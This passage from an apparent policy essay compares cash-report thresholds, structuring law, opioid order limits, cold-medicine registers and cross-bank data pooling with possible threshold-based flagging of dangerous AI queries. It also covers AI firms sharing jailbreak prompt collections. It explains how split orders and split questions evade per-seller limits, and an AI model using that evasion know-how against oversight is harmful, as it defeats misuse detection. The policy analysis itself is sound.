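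Some biosecurity specialists doubt that ordering DNA is the decisive step. Epstein and colleagues cite experts who stress how much skill, including unwritten practical knowledge, it takes to turn pieces of DNA into a working pathogen. If they are right, screening stops fewer attacks than its supporters think, because most people who got the DNA would fail anyway. But the need for skill may not remain a reliable barrier if AI models become good at coaching people through laboratory work. An AI provider would then have to watch for such coaching.

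DNA makers also cannot help with most of the other harms that worry AI companies, such as home-made bombs and attacks on computer networks, because the people planning them don't order genes.

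## Adding up one customer's orders, as banks and drug wholesalers do

For decades, American banks and drug wholesalers have had to review a customer's transactions in total as well as individually. Banks ended up filing far more reports than investigators open. Wholesalers reported too little for years, then began refusing orders for drugs that patients needed.

### A fixed limit and a judgement

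US banks send the government two main kinds of report. They must file the first, the currency transaction report (cash report for short), whenever a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The report gives names, addresses and identification numbers, and it does not imply wrongdoing. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which lets police forces and other agencies search its database.

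Since 1987 banks have had to add up related transactions. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning, and an employee deposits $5,000 into the restaurant's account at another branch in the afternoon. If the bank knows that both deposits are for the restaurant, it must report them as one deposit of $11,000. It must also add up the cash transactions each person makes, even when that person acts for several account holders.

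Adding up a customer's cash transactions is hard because a teller who takes a small deposit cannot know whether the same person will return later that day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that one large bank records who is carrying the cash for transactions of $500 or more, others for every transaction, and three large banks only for transactions above $10,000. Adding up can also link unrelated people. One bank had cash reports naming more than 750 parties, and investigators said that such reports make it difficult to follow the money.

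The cash total resets each business day, so cash reports alone will not show a pattern that develops over weeks. A suspicious-activity report can cover such a pattern. A bank must file one when transactions add up to at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect certain offences, including an attempt to avoid a cash report. It generally has 30 days to file after first noticing the facts. Typically, software flags accounts with unusual activity, and an analyst reads the account history, looks for an innocent explanation and, if there is none, writes up the suspicion.

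### Why splitting deposits became a crime

Until 1986 American courts disagreed about whether customers broke the law by splitting deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, since the duty to report was the bank's. Congress then made this practice, called structuring, a crime in itself, even if the money comes from a legal source. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), structuring covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, by one or more people, if the purpose is to evade the cash report.

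A good argument for such a law is that preventing the bank from making a record makes it harder for the government to prove where the money came from. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals change their behaviour to avoid cash reports, and that this makes them easier to notice in other ways. If they are right, the reporting requirement has some benefit even when banks don't have to file a report.

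But innocent people avoid the reports too. In 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf tried to pay a gambling debt in Reno with $100,000 in cash, learned that the casino would have to report it, and bought bank cheques for less than $10,000 each instead. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. The court called structuring "not inevitably nefarious", since a depositor might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse.

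Congress responded within the year by removing the requirement that the offence be wilful, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. Prosecutors must still show that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it, but they no longer have to show that the person knew evasion was a crime.

The government could also take the money without charging anyone. In 2013 tax investigators seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa that accepted only cash. She said her mother had told her years earlier that deposits below $10,000 saved the bank paperwork. The government returned the money after *The New York Times* wrote about her in October 2014.

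Her case was fairly typical of these seizures. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) examined a sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2015 in which agents had seized money mainly because of structuring. In 83% of them, the money had a legal source and the auditors found no tax violation, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2017). Another 9.4% involved illegal activity or illegally obtained money. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports that $17.1 million was forfeited in the 231 legal-source cases.

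Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits and usually interviewed the owner only after taking the money. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it.

The audit establishes that a pattern of deposits below the threshold, with nothing else to support it, was poor evidence of the crimes the reporting system exists to detect. The 83% does not mean that most people who structure deposits are innocent of other crimes, because agents who found drug money could seize it as drug money, and such a case would not be in the sample.

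The head of the tax investigators correctly replied that his unit had never broken the law, which covers legal and illegal money alike (Accounting Today, *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). The unit had already stopped seizing legal money for structuring alone in October 2014, except in unusual circumstances, and Congress wrote a similar limit into law in 2019.

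The rule can still bring suspicion on customers who only want privacy. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it up when asked for personal details, and the bank may then have to file a suspicious-activity report about them. Banks and other businesses reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

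### How often investigators use the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports. FinCEN has estimated that each cash report takes about eight minutes, which works out to roughly $3.40 per report, or $73 million a year. Some banks told GAO that each report actually cost between $10 and $81, which would bring the total to between $215 million and $1.7 billion.

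Banks, casinos and others filed about 167 million cash reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them during those years through FinCEN's search system. Some agencies also copy the data into their own computers, but GAO could count that use only for 2023, when agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports through either route.

Neither figure measures usefulness exactly, because an investigator can read a summary on the results page without opening the report, or download thousands of reports and never look at them. In 2023, agencies opened 52% of reports naming more than 50 parties, compared with 2.3% of all cash reports. The count can be misleading, because a report with more names matches more searches whether or not it helps anyone.

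By contrast, the tax investigators' own statistics show that they searched the bank data in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and that 66.8% of the investigations they opened had a main suspect who appeared in a cash report. The unit's chief called the data "often the first signal that something isn't right" (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*).

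Both sets of numbers can be true because the tax investigators measure the share of their cases that have a report, which resembles recall, while GAO measures the share of reports that anyone opened, which is closer to precision. The tax unit has been starting somewhat under 3,000 investigations a year. If two thirds of 3,000 suspects had 50 cash reports each, that would make 100,000 reports, or about 0.5% of those filed in 2025.

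The statistics also don't provide a comparison for the 66.8%. People suspected of tax fraud often own shops and restaurants that take a lot of cash, and honest owners of such businesses appear in cash reports too. A search also counts towards the 94% even if it finds nothing.

The share of investigations that began with a report is a better measure of whether reports reveal unknown offenders. In 2025, 11.7% of the unit's investigations began with a report, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report, so cash reports started about 1% of all its investigations. GAO's older figure is similar, at about 35 cases a year from 2020 to 2022, or around one for every half a million cash reports. Investigators mainly use cash reports to look up people whose names they already have.

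In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies with direct access called cash reports important to their investigations or prosecutions. But 90% said they could have used suspicious-activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently.

Better evidence would require agencies to record which reports helped, but only an estimated 13% track their use of cash reports at all. Of the 23 agencies that described how, two tracked results such as convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that FinCEN therefore could not tell banks much about which of their reports were useful. FinCEN does survey its users, and 91% of respondents said in 2025 that the data was valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But according to GAO, response rates to its surveys from 2018 to 2022 were between 2% and 10%, and users who find the data useless seldom respond.

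Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of cash reports in 2023 by 65%. Raising it to $72,880, the 1972 threshold of $10,000 adjusted for inflation, would have cut the number by at least 90%. Tax investigators object that in nearly half of the investigations they opened in 2025, the main suspect had a cash report under $20,000. Many of those suspects may also have had larger reports, so the figure doesn't show how many leads investigators would lose with a higher threshold.

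The dollar amount in a report is a weak guide to whether investigators will open it. In 2023 they opened 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. The type of business that filed the report mattered more. Investigators opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, but under 3% of those from banks and credit unions.

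### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a launderer can face a fine, bad publicity and years of close supervision, but one that reports an innocent customer loses only some staff time. American law protects the bank from being sued over the report and forbids it to tell the customer that the report exists, so the customer can't complain. Reporting to protect oneself, rather than because the information seems useful, is called defensive reporting.

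The incentive is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a transaction is criminal and that the authorities will later blame the bank for missing it, F the cost of being blamed, and c the cost of a report. A bank that considers only its own costs will report whenever

p × F > c.

If filing a report costs a bank $100 and being blamed for not reporting a transaction costs it $1 million, the bank should report any transaction with more than a one-in-10,000 chance of bringing that blame. If the government raises the penalty to $10 million, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), the economist Előd Takáts described how fines can become so high that a bank reports everything. Its reports then no longer help investigators decide where to look, because the bank hasn't singled out any transactions.

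Banks' rare use of exemptions supports the theory. Banks can stop filing cash reports on certain low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more risk of breaking the rules than filing. The growth in suspicious-activity reports, from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, is weaker evidence because fraud may also have grown.

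Banks may also overestimate the danger of an honest mistake. FinCEN listed only three fines in fiscal year 2025, among about 335,000 businesses and others that file reports. Nearly all of the $1.3 billion in fines came from TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years and had employees who took bribes from launderers. But examiners could criticise a bank for a single missing report, so banks wrote long explanations of why they had not reported something. The law firm WilmerHale, in *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), describes this as a significant expense with little benefit to investigators.

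The Treasury now largely agrees with the banks. In *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley* (2025), Hurley blamed regulatory pressure for a growing number of less useful reports. He called it "a foolish waste of time" to report structuring by businesses that a bank knows are legitimate, and said some of those businesses lose their accounts as a result.

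### What has changed since 2025

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious-activity report. They also said banks do not have to document a decision not to report, or separately review every customer they have already reported. The agencies presented this as an explanation of existing law.

In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would go further. Once a bank had properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures. FinCEN concedes in the proposal that no institution can detect and report every potentially illegal transaction, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

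This deals with defensive reporting more directly than a higher threshold would, because a bank risks less by leaving a doubtful case unreported. It also gives a careless bank less to fear. Hurley asked his audience of compliance staff how to stop chief executives from simply pocketing the savings.

The proposal did not address the $10,000 limit. Lawmakers of both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it, according to a July report, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds for both kinds of report and might consider how long a bank has known the customer, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). A long, uneventful history is some evidence of innocence, but relying on it would also make it harder to detect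 a respected customer who turns to crime.

In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identifying details on much smaller international transfers (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). But money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The government is trying a low threshold where it thinks crime is common while considering a higher one everywhere else, which makes sense if crime rates differ that much.

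### Opioid orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency

Drug wholesalers have no equivalent of the $10,000 rule. A federal regulation from 1971 requires them to run a system that detects orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The regulation does not define "unusual", and the DEA has generally declined to approve any particular formula.

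Wholesalers therefore set their own limits, usually a monthly quantity for each pharmacy and each family of drugs. Some started from the pharmacy's past orders and added a margin. This flags a pharmacy whose orders suddenly jump, but misses one that has always bought far too much. Others used a multiple of what similar pharmacies bought. This catches the pharmacy that has always bought too much, but it also flags one that orders a lot because it is next to a cancer hospital, unless someone has grouped it with similar pharmacies.

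For years many wholesalers did not seriously enforce even generous limits. In two years, wholesalers sent nearly nine million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. Between 2008 and 2013 McKesson, one of the three largest wholesalers, handled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs at its Colorado warehouse and reported 16 as suspicious. In 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million over failures there and elsewhere.

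The formula for banks explains the difference if c includes lost business. A bank can usually keep the account of a customer it reports, so reporting costs little. A wholesaler that reported a pharmacy and then refused its orders lost the sales and perhaps the customer. As long as the DEA seldom punished anyone, wholesalers lost less money by not reporting.

The most important court ruling on what a wholesaler must do after flagging an order concerned Masters Pharmaceutical, a smaller firm in Ohio. Its software compared each order with the pharmacy's earlier ones and held those that were unusually large or frequent or broke the pattern. Staff were then supposed to find out why those orders were unusual. In many cases they released the order after a superficial explanation or none, or reduced or deleted it to bring the total within the limit, and they reported hardly any of these orders to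 the DEA. The DEA revoked the firm's registration in 2015.

In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision. Masters argued that the agency had invented new duties. The court replied that an order showing one of the regulation's three signs is suspicious even without other evidence that someone will divert the drugs. Staff can clear the order only by finding a good explanation and checking it. If they can't, the wholesaler must report the order and then either refuse to ship it or investigate until it can conclude that diversion is unlikely.

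The ruling is reasonable on its facts, since a detector is useless if staff routinely override it. But it also gives a firm with a sensitive detector more legal duties than a firm with a crude one. A cautious wholesaler can avoid investigating by refusing every order above the limit, which harms patients.

### Limits that reached patients

Complaints about this began before the ruling. In 2015 GAO estimated from a survey that more than half of wholesalers had tightened their limits on controlled drugs, and that most of those had done so largely because of DEA enforcement. Many pharmacies said the tighter limits had greatly reduced their ability to supply people with legitimate needs.

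The pressure grew after the three largest wholesalers agreed in 2021 to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of lawsuits. The settlement requires them to block and report orders above a pharmacy's limit, and it set up a shared data centre so that each can account for what the others supply. In March 2023 *The New York Times* reported that pharmacists around the country could not get enough of some controlled drugs, including painkillers and treatments for attention deficit disorder and anxiety. Wholesalers were not supposed to tell pharmacists how they calculated the limits, so pharmacists often discovered a limit only when an order failed to arrive.

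The most troubling example is buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction. Patients who suddenly stop taking it are at high risk of relapse and overdose. Because it is a controlled drug, wholesalers' systems tracked orders for it too, and a pharmacy that took on more addiction patients could look like one supplying dealers. In 2024 the DEA and the federal health department pointed out to wholesalers that no federal rule limits the quantity a pharmacy may order, and urged them to re-examine their thresholds.

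Nobody has counted the patients who went without medicine because of these limits. The evidence comes mostly from pharmacists, who may blame a wholesaler for a shortage that began at a factory, as some shortages of attention deficit drugs did. The limits' benefits are just as uncertain. Sales of prescription opioids have fallen a great deal since about 2012, but doctors also changed how they prescribe, and illegally made fentanyl came to cause most overdose deaths.

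### A threshold for AI queries

An AI provider could copy either system by counting each user's questions on dangerous subjects and flagging anyone who exceeds a limit, but the count would be a poor measure of danger. Adding up dollars or pills gives an amount of money or drugs, whereas 50 questions about toxins may be the same basic question asked in 50 ways, or a pharmacology student's questions over a semester. The highest totals would mostly belong to toxicologists, nurses and students, while someone planning harm might need only a few answers.

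Combining the likelihood ratios of everything a user asks would be better than counting the questions. A question that innocent people ask just as often as plotters has a ratio of 1, so a heavy user does not become more suspicious by asking many of them. But someone has to estimate the ratios, and a student's questions for one course are related to each other, as a rocket hobbyist's purchases are, so treating them as independent could count the same evidence more than once.

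Comparing users with their peers would help AI providers, as it helps wholesalers that classify their pharmacies correctly. But a wholesaler can classify a pharmacy by its licence and years of orders, while an AI provider often doesn't know whether a user is a nurse. Without that knowledge, it would compare a nurse with people who use the chatbot for recipes.

The provider would also have to decide whether to publish the limit. Cash customers who learn of the $10,000 rule sometimes change their deposits for innocent reasons and then look like launderers. AI users who know of a limit might likewise ration their questions or open a second account for privacy, so a provider should not treat avoidance as proof of bad intent. A secret limit prevents some of this, but honest users can then reach it without warning, like the pharmacist whose order never arrives.

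The response to a customer who exceeds the limit matters more than where the limit is set. A cash report does not stop the deposit, and most customers are no worse off for it, but a blocked drug order can leave a patient without treatment. A high total of individually innocent questions could justify having a reviewer or a more careful program read the user's history, but it is too weak a reason to cut the user off.

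Legislators could easily recreate the banks' problem by fining AI companies for every plot they fail to report, but never for a needless report. The companies would then send the police everything above a very low score. An AI provider still has the chance, which the banks missed, to record what its reviewers conclude about each flag and to check a random sample of users below the limit. It would then at least know how often its reviewers thought a flag was worth their time, something FinCEN still cannot tell the banks about their cash reports after more than 50 years.

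## Combining what several sellers see

A customer who stays below every seller's limit can still buy too much in total. Each seller may check the customer, review the order and keep proper records, and still see only a harmless part of the whole.

Suppose a plotter buys from five shops, and each shop sees behavior that is nine times as likely from a plotter as from any other customer. If one customer in a million is a plotter, one shop's evidence raises the odds that this customer is a plotter to about 1:111,000, which is too low to justify action. If the five observations are independent, they multiply the odds by 9⁵, or 59,049, and raise them to about 1:17.

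To do this calculation, someone has to recognise that the five customers are the same person and be allowed to compare the records. The observations also have to be independent. They aren't if the customer is a rocket hobbyist, because one innocent hobby explains what all five shops saw. Several industries have tried to combine records anyway, or plan to.

| | Who holds the combined data | When a record is shared |
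|---|---|---|
| US register of cold-medicine sales | A contractor that manufacturers pay | At every sale |
| Opioid data centre, as planned | An outside operator | Daily or nearly so |
| TMNL, a joint venture of Dutch banks | The joint venture | Routinely |
| COSMIC, a platform for banks in Singapore | The financial regulator's platform | When a customer shows enough warning signs |
| US policy on synthetic DNA | Federal authorities | When a screener or supplier reports an order |

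### Registers of cold-medicine sales

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, can be made into methamphetamine. Since 2006 US federal law has limited how much of it one customer may buy in a day and in a month, and has required pharmacies to keep a log of buyers. But a pharmacist with a paper log could not see what a customer had bought at other pharmacies.

Most states now use an electronic register called the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx). It adds up each person's purchases at participating pharmacies, including those in other states, and alerts the sales clerk to stop a sale that would exceed the limit. According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), NPLEx blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states in 2011 and allowed about 15.5 million, so it stopped just under 3% of attempts. Some of the blocked customers were too young or had been convicted of making the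 drug. The others presumably included both parents with several sick children and people buying for a drug lab, but the count does not separate them.

The register enforced the limit, but it did not reduce the number of labs. Lab operators recruited other people to buy for them, a practice that police call smurfing. Each recruit bought a legal amount, so the register, which added up purchases by person, did not block them. In 2012 a routine traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months. The register had blocked one of their purchases. False names also made the records less useful in court, and prosecutors increasingly wanted eyewitnesses or surveillance before filing charges.

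GAO looked at the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. Between 2007 and 2011, the number of lab incidents recorded by police rose from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. A simpler method of making the drug became more common during those years, so the numbers might have risen even more without tracking. Still, they provide no evidence that tracking solved the problem. Tennessee joined NPLEx in January 2012, and the Tennessee Comptroller (2014) found no substantial decrease afterwards.

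Police did find NPLEx useful for following people they already suspected. A drug squad in Tennessee set an alert on one man, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and found that he had sold it to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. But officers in Tennessee and Indiana regretted losing their older systems, which recorded purchases above the limit without stopping them. An illegal purchase had given them grounds for a search warrant, but NPLEx blocked such purchases, so the buyers no longer stood out.

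Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine, from 2006 and 2010 respectively. Meth lab incidents fell in both states. In GAO's statistical model, Oregon's rule was associated with a drop of more than 90% after adjusting for other factors, although two other studies had found no such effect. Oregon's count had already fallen by nearly 63% in the year before the rule, and the counts in all its neighbouring states, which had no such rule, fell by 76% to 94% between 2005 and 2011. *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (Carnevale Associates, 2015), funded by the White House drug-policy office, concluded that the apparent link between the laws and the decline was spurious, which seems the safer reading, at least for Oregon.

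Buyers could also avoid the prescription rules by crossing the state line. In less than a year, people with Oregon identity documents made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states. Some of these buyers were surely treating a cold, but whenever police could trace the pseudoephedrine found in Oregon's remaining labs, it came from those states. Arkansas and Alabama changed their laws so that people from Mississippi could no longer buy there without a prescription.

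Some patients may also have gone without medicine. Sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine products in Mississippi fell by about three quarters between 2009 and 2011. GAO could not tell how much of the drop came from people making methamphetamine and how much from people with a blocked nose, though officials and patient groups heard few complaints.

Manufacturers pay for NPLEx and had an interest in an alternative to prescriptions. Their trade association, CHPA (2021), campaigned against Oregon's rule and called the register "the superior approach" when the state repealed the rule. Oregon was the 38th state to adopt the register. Mississippi also dropped its prescription rule, and since January 2022 people have been able to buy the medicines without a prescription nationwide.

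Methamphetamine is still plentiful, but home labs have meanwhile become much rarer. The register accounts for little of that decline. DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025) links the steep fall in lab seizures to Mexican producers, whose industrial output American labs could not match in quantity or quality.

The register still records the names of millions of people with colds, and states differ on how freely police may read them. A law reproduced by the Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2025) gives officers real-time access through a website. The Oregon bill lets them obtain information from the log with a subpoena, according to *HB 2648 Staff Measure Summary* (Droppers, 2021). A subpoena is enough to investigate a suspect, which is how police have mostly used the register, but it doesn't let them search everyone's purchases for signs of a buying ring.

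### The opioid data centre

A pharmacy can buy from several drug wholesalers, each of which knows only what it has shipped itself. Wholesalers have long had to report their opioid shipments to the Drug Enforcement Administration, so the agency could have added up the pills going to the pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, while the deliveries continued. Until 2018, Congress did not require the agency to tell wholesalers how much each pharmacy was getting from all of them combined.

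The settlement with the three largest wholesalers added a second combined record. The attorneys general of 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories agreed to the project, according to National Opioid Settlement's *Clearinghouse RFP* (2022), which invited proposals from companies to run it. The operator would collect the wholesalers' sales of controlled and other prescription drugs daily or almost daily, and let the wholesalers and state regulators see the results. Sales of non-controlled drugs help distinguish a pharmacy that sells almost nothing but opioids from one that serves a whole town.

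The plan also covers dispensing data, which show what pharmacies hand out to patients. These could show wholesalers whether a large order matches real prescriptions, which they have always had to guess. But the invitation includes these data only "to the extent possible", once an advisory panel has worked out how to get them. The *Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022) makes the data centre responsible for collecting them instead of each wholesaler, so fewer companies handle information about patients' medicines.

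The data centre seems to have had no public evaluation comparable to GAO's work on cold medicines. Criticism so far has focused on the settlement's order limits. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes reports that the limits have made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine, an addiction treatment.

A complete shared record could make that problem worse. A pharmacy that reaches one wholesaler's limit may be able to buy from another, which helps a pharmacy with many addiction patients as much as one that supplies dealers. If every wholesaler sees the same total and applies the same kind of limit, neither pharmacy can buy more elsewhere. Mistaken refusals are then harder for customers to get around, so wholesalers need to judge each case better than they would with separate records.

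### Dutch banks pool their payments

Banks have the same difficulty with money launderers. The Dutch government argued that criminals often keep money at several banks to avoid attention, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and it proposed a law to let banks monitor transactions together.

Five banks had already set up a company for the purpose, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL). The banks handled 9.8 billion payments a year, and Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking’s transaction monitoring utility gets green light* describes the aim as finding unusual patterns that no single bank could spot. If a company received money from accounts at four banks and sent it on through a fifth, each bank would see a few ordinary transfers, but TMNL could see the whole route. When TMNL found an unusual pattern, each bank investigated its own customers.

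The European Union's new anti-money-laundering rulebook ended this, because it permits joint monitoring only for high-risk customers (Privacy-Web, *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*). In February 2024, a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL could not continue as it was because its way of working lacked a legal basis (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). The banks decided in July to wind it down (O’Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks’ AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

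Legislators set the limit because nearly everyone in the Netherlands has a bank account, very few people launder money, and payments reveal a great deal about someone's health, politics and private life. The Dutch data protection authority had warned that the government's proposal would lead to mass surveillance by banks.

But limiting pooled data to high-risk customers also removes most of what made TMNL useful, because a launderer who splits money well between banks looks low-risk at each one. The dispute was about the legal basis, so TMNL's closure is weak evidence about whether joint monitoring can find launderers.

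The new rules still allow some cooperation. Birgit Snijder-Kuipers, a professor of compliance quoted by Privacy-Web, stresses that they set conditions for careful exchange. Projective Group's *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) says they even appear to offer more room for cooperation, through information-sharing partnerships. Such partnerships would probably resemble Singapore's system more than TMNL.

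### Singapore shares only above a threshold

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. It covers three risks: the misuse of companies to hide who owns money, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined warning signs, according to The Asian Banker (2024).

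How much a bank may share depends on how suspicious the customer's behaviour is. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes the three stages MAS proposed. A bank that has noticed warning signs can ask another bank for information to confirm or clear its suspicion, but must explain what it saw. If the customer's behaviour crosses a higher threshold, the bank can send information without being asked. In the most serious cases, it can alert the other banks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* explains that MAS discloses the thresholds only to the banks, so that criminals can't deliberately stay just below them.

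MAS considers the early results encouraging. Banks have filed additional suspicious-activity reports because of what they learned and closed a significant number of suspicious accounts after reviewing them, according to Fintech News Singapore. Over the next two years, MAS will add more banks and more kinds of crime (Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026)).

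These results are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the suspicions were right. An additional report is useful only if investigators can act on it, and a closed account might have belonged to a launderer or to an honest trader with complicated paperwork. Sharing makes wrongly suspecting an honest trader more harmful, because one bank's suspicion may soon spread to six banks.

COSMIC leaves most customers unaffected because banks share nothing about people who show no warning signs, but it therefore helps with distributed intent only after at least one bank has become suspicious. In the example of the five shops, if nobody may share evidence below a likelihood ratio of 100, each shop keeps its ratio of nine to itself and nobody multiplies the five ratios together. The MAS proposal sets a lower threshold for asking questions than for volunteering information, which reduces this problem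 but does not remove it.

### What Project Aurora measured

The best-known figures on combining bank data come from Project Aurora, an experiment by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS created artificial payment data and hid patterns of money laundering in it. The data covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. Researchers then tested whether machine learning and network analysis of the payments could find the launderers, using techniques that protect sensitive information when institutions analyse data together.

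BIS reports that the collaborative methods detected up to three times more money laundering than today's approach, in which each bank applies fixed rules to its own data. They also reduced false positives by up to 80%. If 1 flag in 100 was correct before, achieving both improvements in full would give 3 correct flags for about every 20 false ones, so about 13% would be correct. Both figures are best cases, however, and a system may not reach them at the same setting.

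BIS's headline comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing data, because the new methods both use combined data and replace fixed rules with machine learning. A bank might get part of the gain by buying better software without sharing any data.

Because the data are artificial, the researchers know who the launderers are and can calculate recall, which real banks can't do. But the researchers also decided what laundering looks like, and real launderers would change their methods once they knew that banks were comparing payments. Real innocent customers probably also behave more oddly than simulated ones. Aurora makes a good case for trying shared monitoring on real payments, under a law that allows it, but we can't predict from it how many honest customers a real system would flag.

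### DNA orders split among suppliers

A buyer of synthetic DNA can split an order among several suppliers. Screening software can often recognise part of a dangerous virus on its own, so each supplier may well flag its share. But these parts have many innocent uses, such as vaccine research, and a specialist reviewing one part can't tell that another supplier has sold the same customer the next one. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported a test, carried out with the FBI's approval, in which most of the suppliers they tried filled such orders.

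Biosecurity specialists have suggested that suppliers enter their orders in a shared record, so that software could detect when parts from different suppliers belong together. Suppliers have good reason to be wary, because a sequence can reveal what a drug company is working on years before it publishes anything, and a customer list is valuable to competitors. Someone would also have to pay for the record and guard it against thieves, who could use it to learn who works with dangerous sequences.

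Sharing records could also expose suppliers to liability. A supplier that could have seen the other orders might be blamed for missing a connection, and an innocent customer might sue if it refused them because of another supplier's mistake. The same incentives lead banks to report too much, and suppliers with a shared record would probably refuse too many orders unless the law protected honest mistakes of both kinds.

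A record of only the flagged orders would be easier to accept and cheaper to guard. If screening flags about 5% of orders, the sequences in the other 95% would stay out of it. The record would miss any part that no supplier had flagged, just as COSMIC misses customers whom no bank suspects. But the loss is smaller for DNA, because a dangerous sequence often looks suspicious by itself, unlike an ordinary bank transfer.

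The American policy of November 2026 only partly helps to combine what suppliers see. Each supplier can meet its duties without knowing what any other has sold. The records that suppliers must keep will mostly help investigators who already have a suspect and can ask several suppliers about the same name.

The policy does make it easier for some organisations to notice a split order. A screener that works for several suppliers could compare their orders, if its contracts and software allow it. To protect trade secrets, some screening systems encrypt orders so that even the operator can't read them, which can make comparison harder. Federal authorities such as the FBI will receive reports from many screeners and could look for parts that fit together. Whether anyone will have to look for them may depend on procedures that NIST, the standards agency, has yet to write. No one will see parts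 from suppliers outside the policy, which can still sell to buyers without federal money.

### What AI companies tell each other

AI companies exchange information about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

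In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sorts this information into weaknesses of models, such as ways around their safeguards, threats to models, and abilities of models that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum worked out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged safety procedures and collections of prompts that get past safeguards, and that this has helped them make their models safer.

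This is useful because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. But it concerns attacks on the models, and someone who asks three chatbots one innocent-looking question each has not attacked any of them and would hardly fit the agreement. The Forum's definition of threats does allow members to share information about people who may be behind an attack, but a company has to suspect someone before it can name them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* describes reports to the authorities as typically going one way, from industry to an authority, after an incident.

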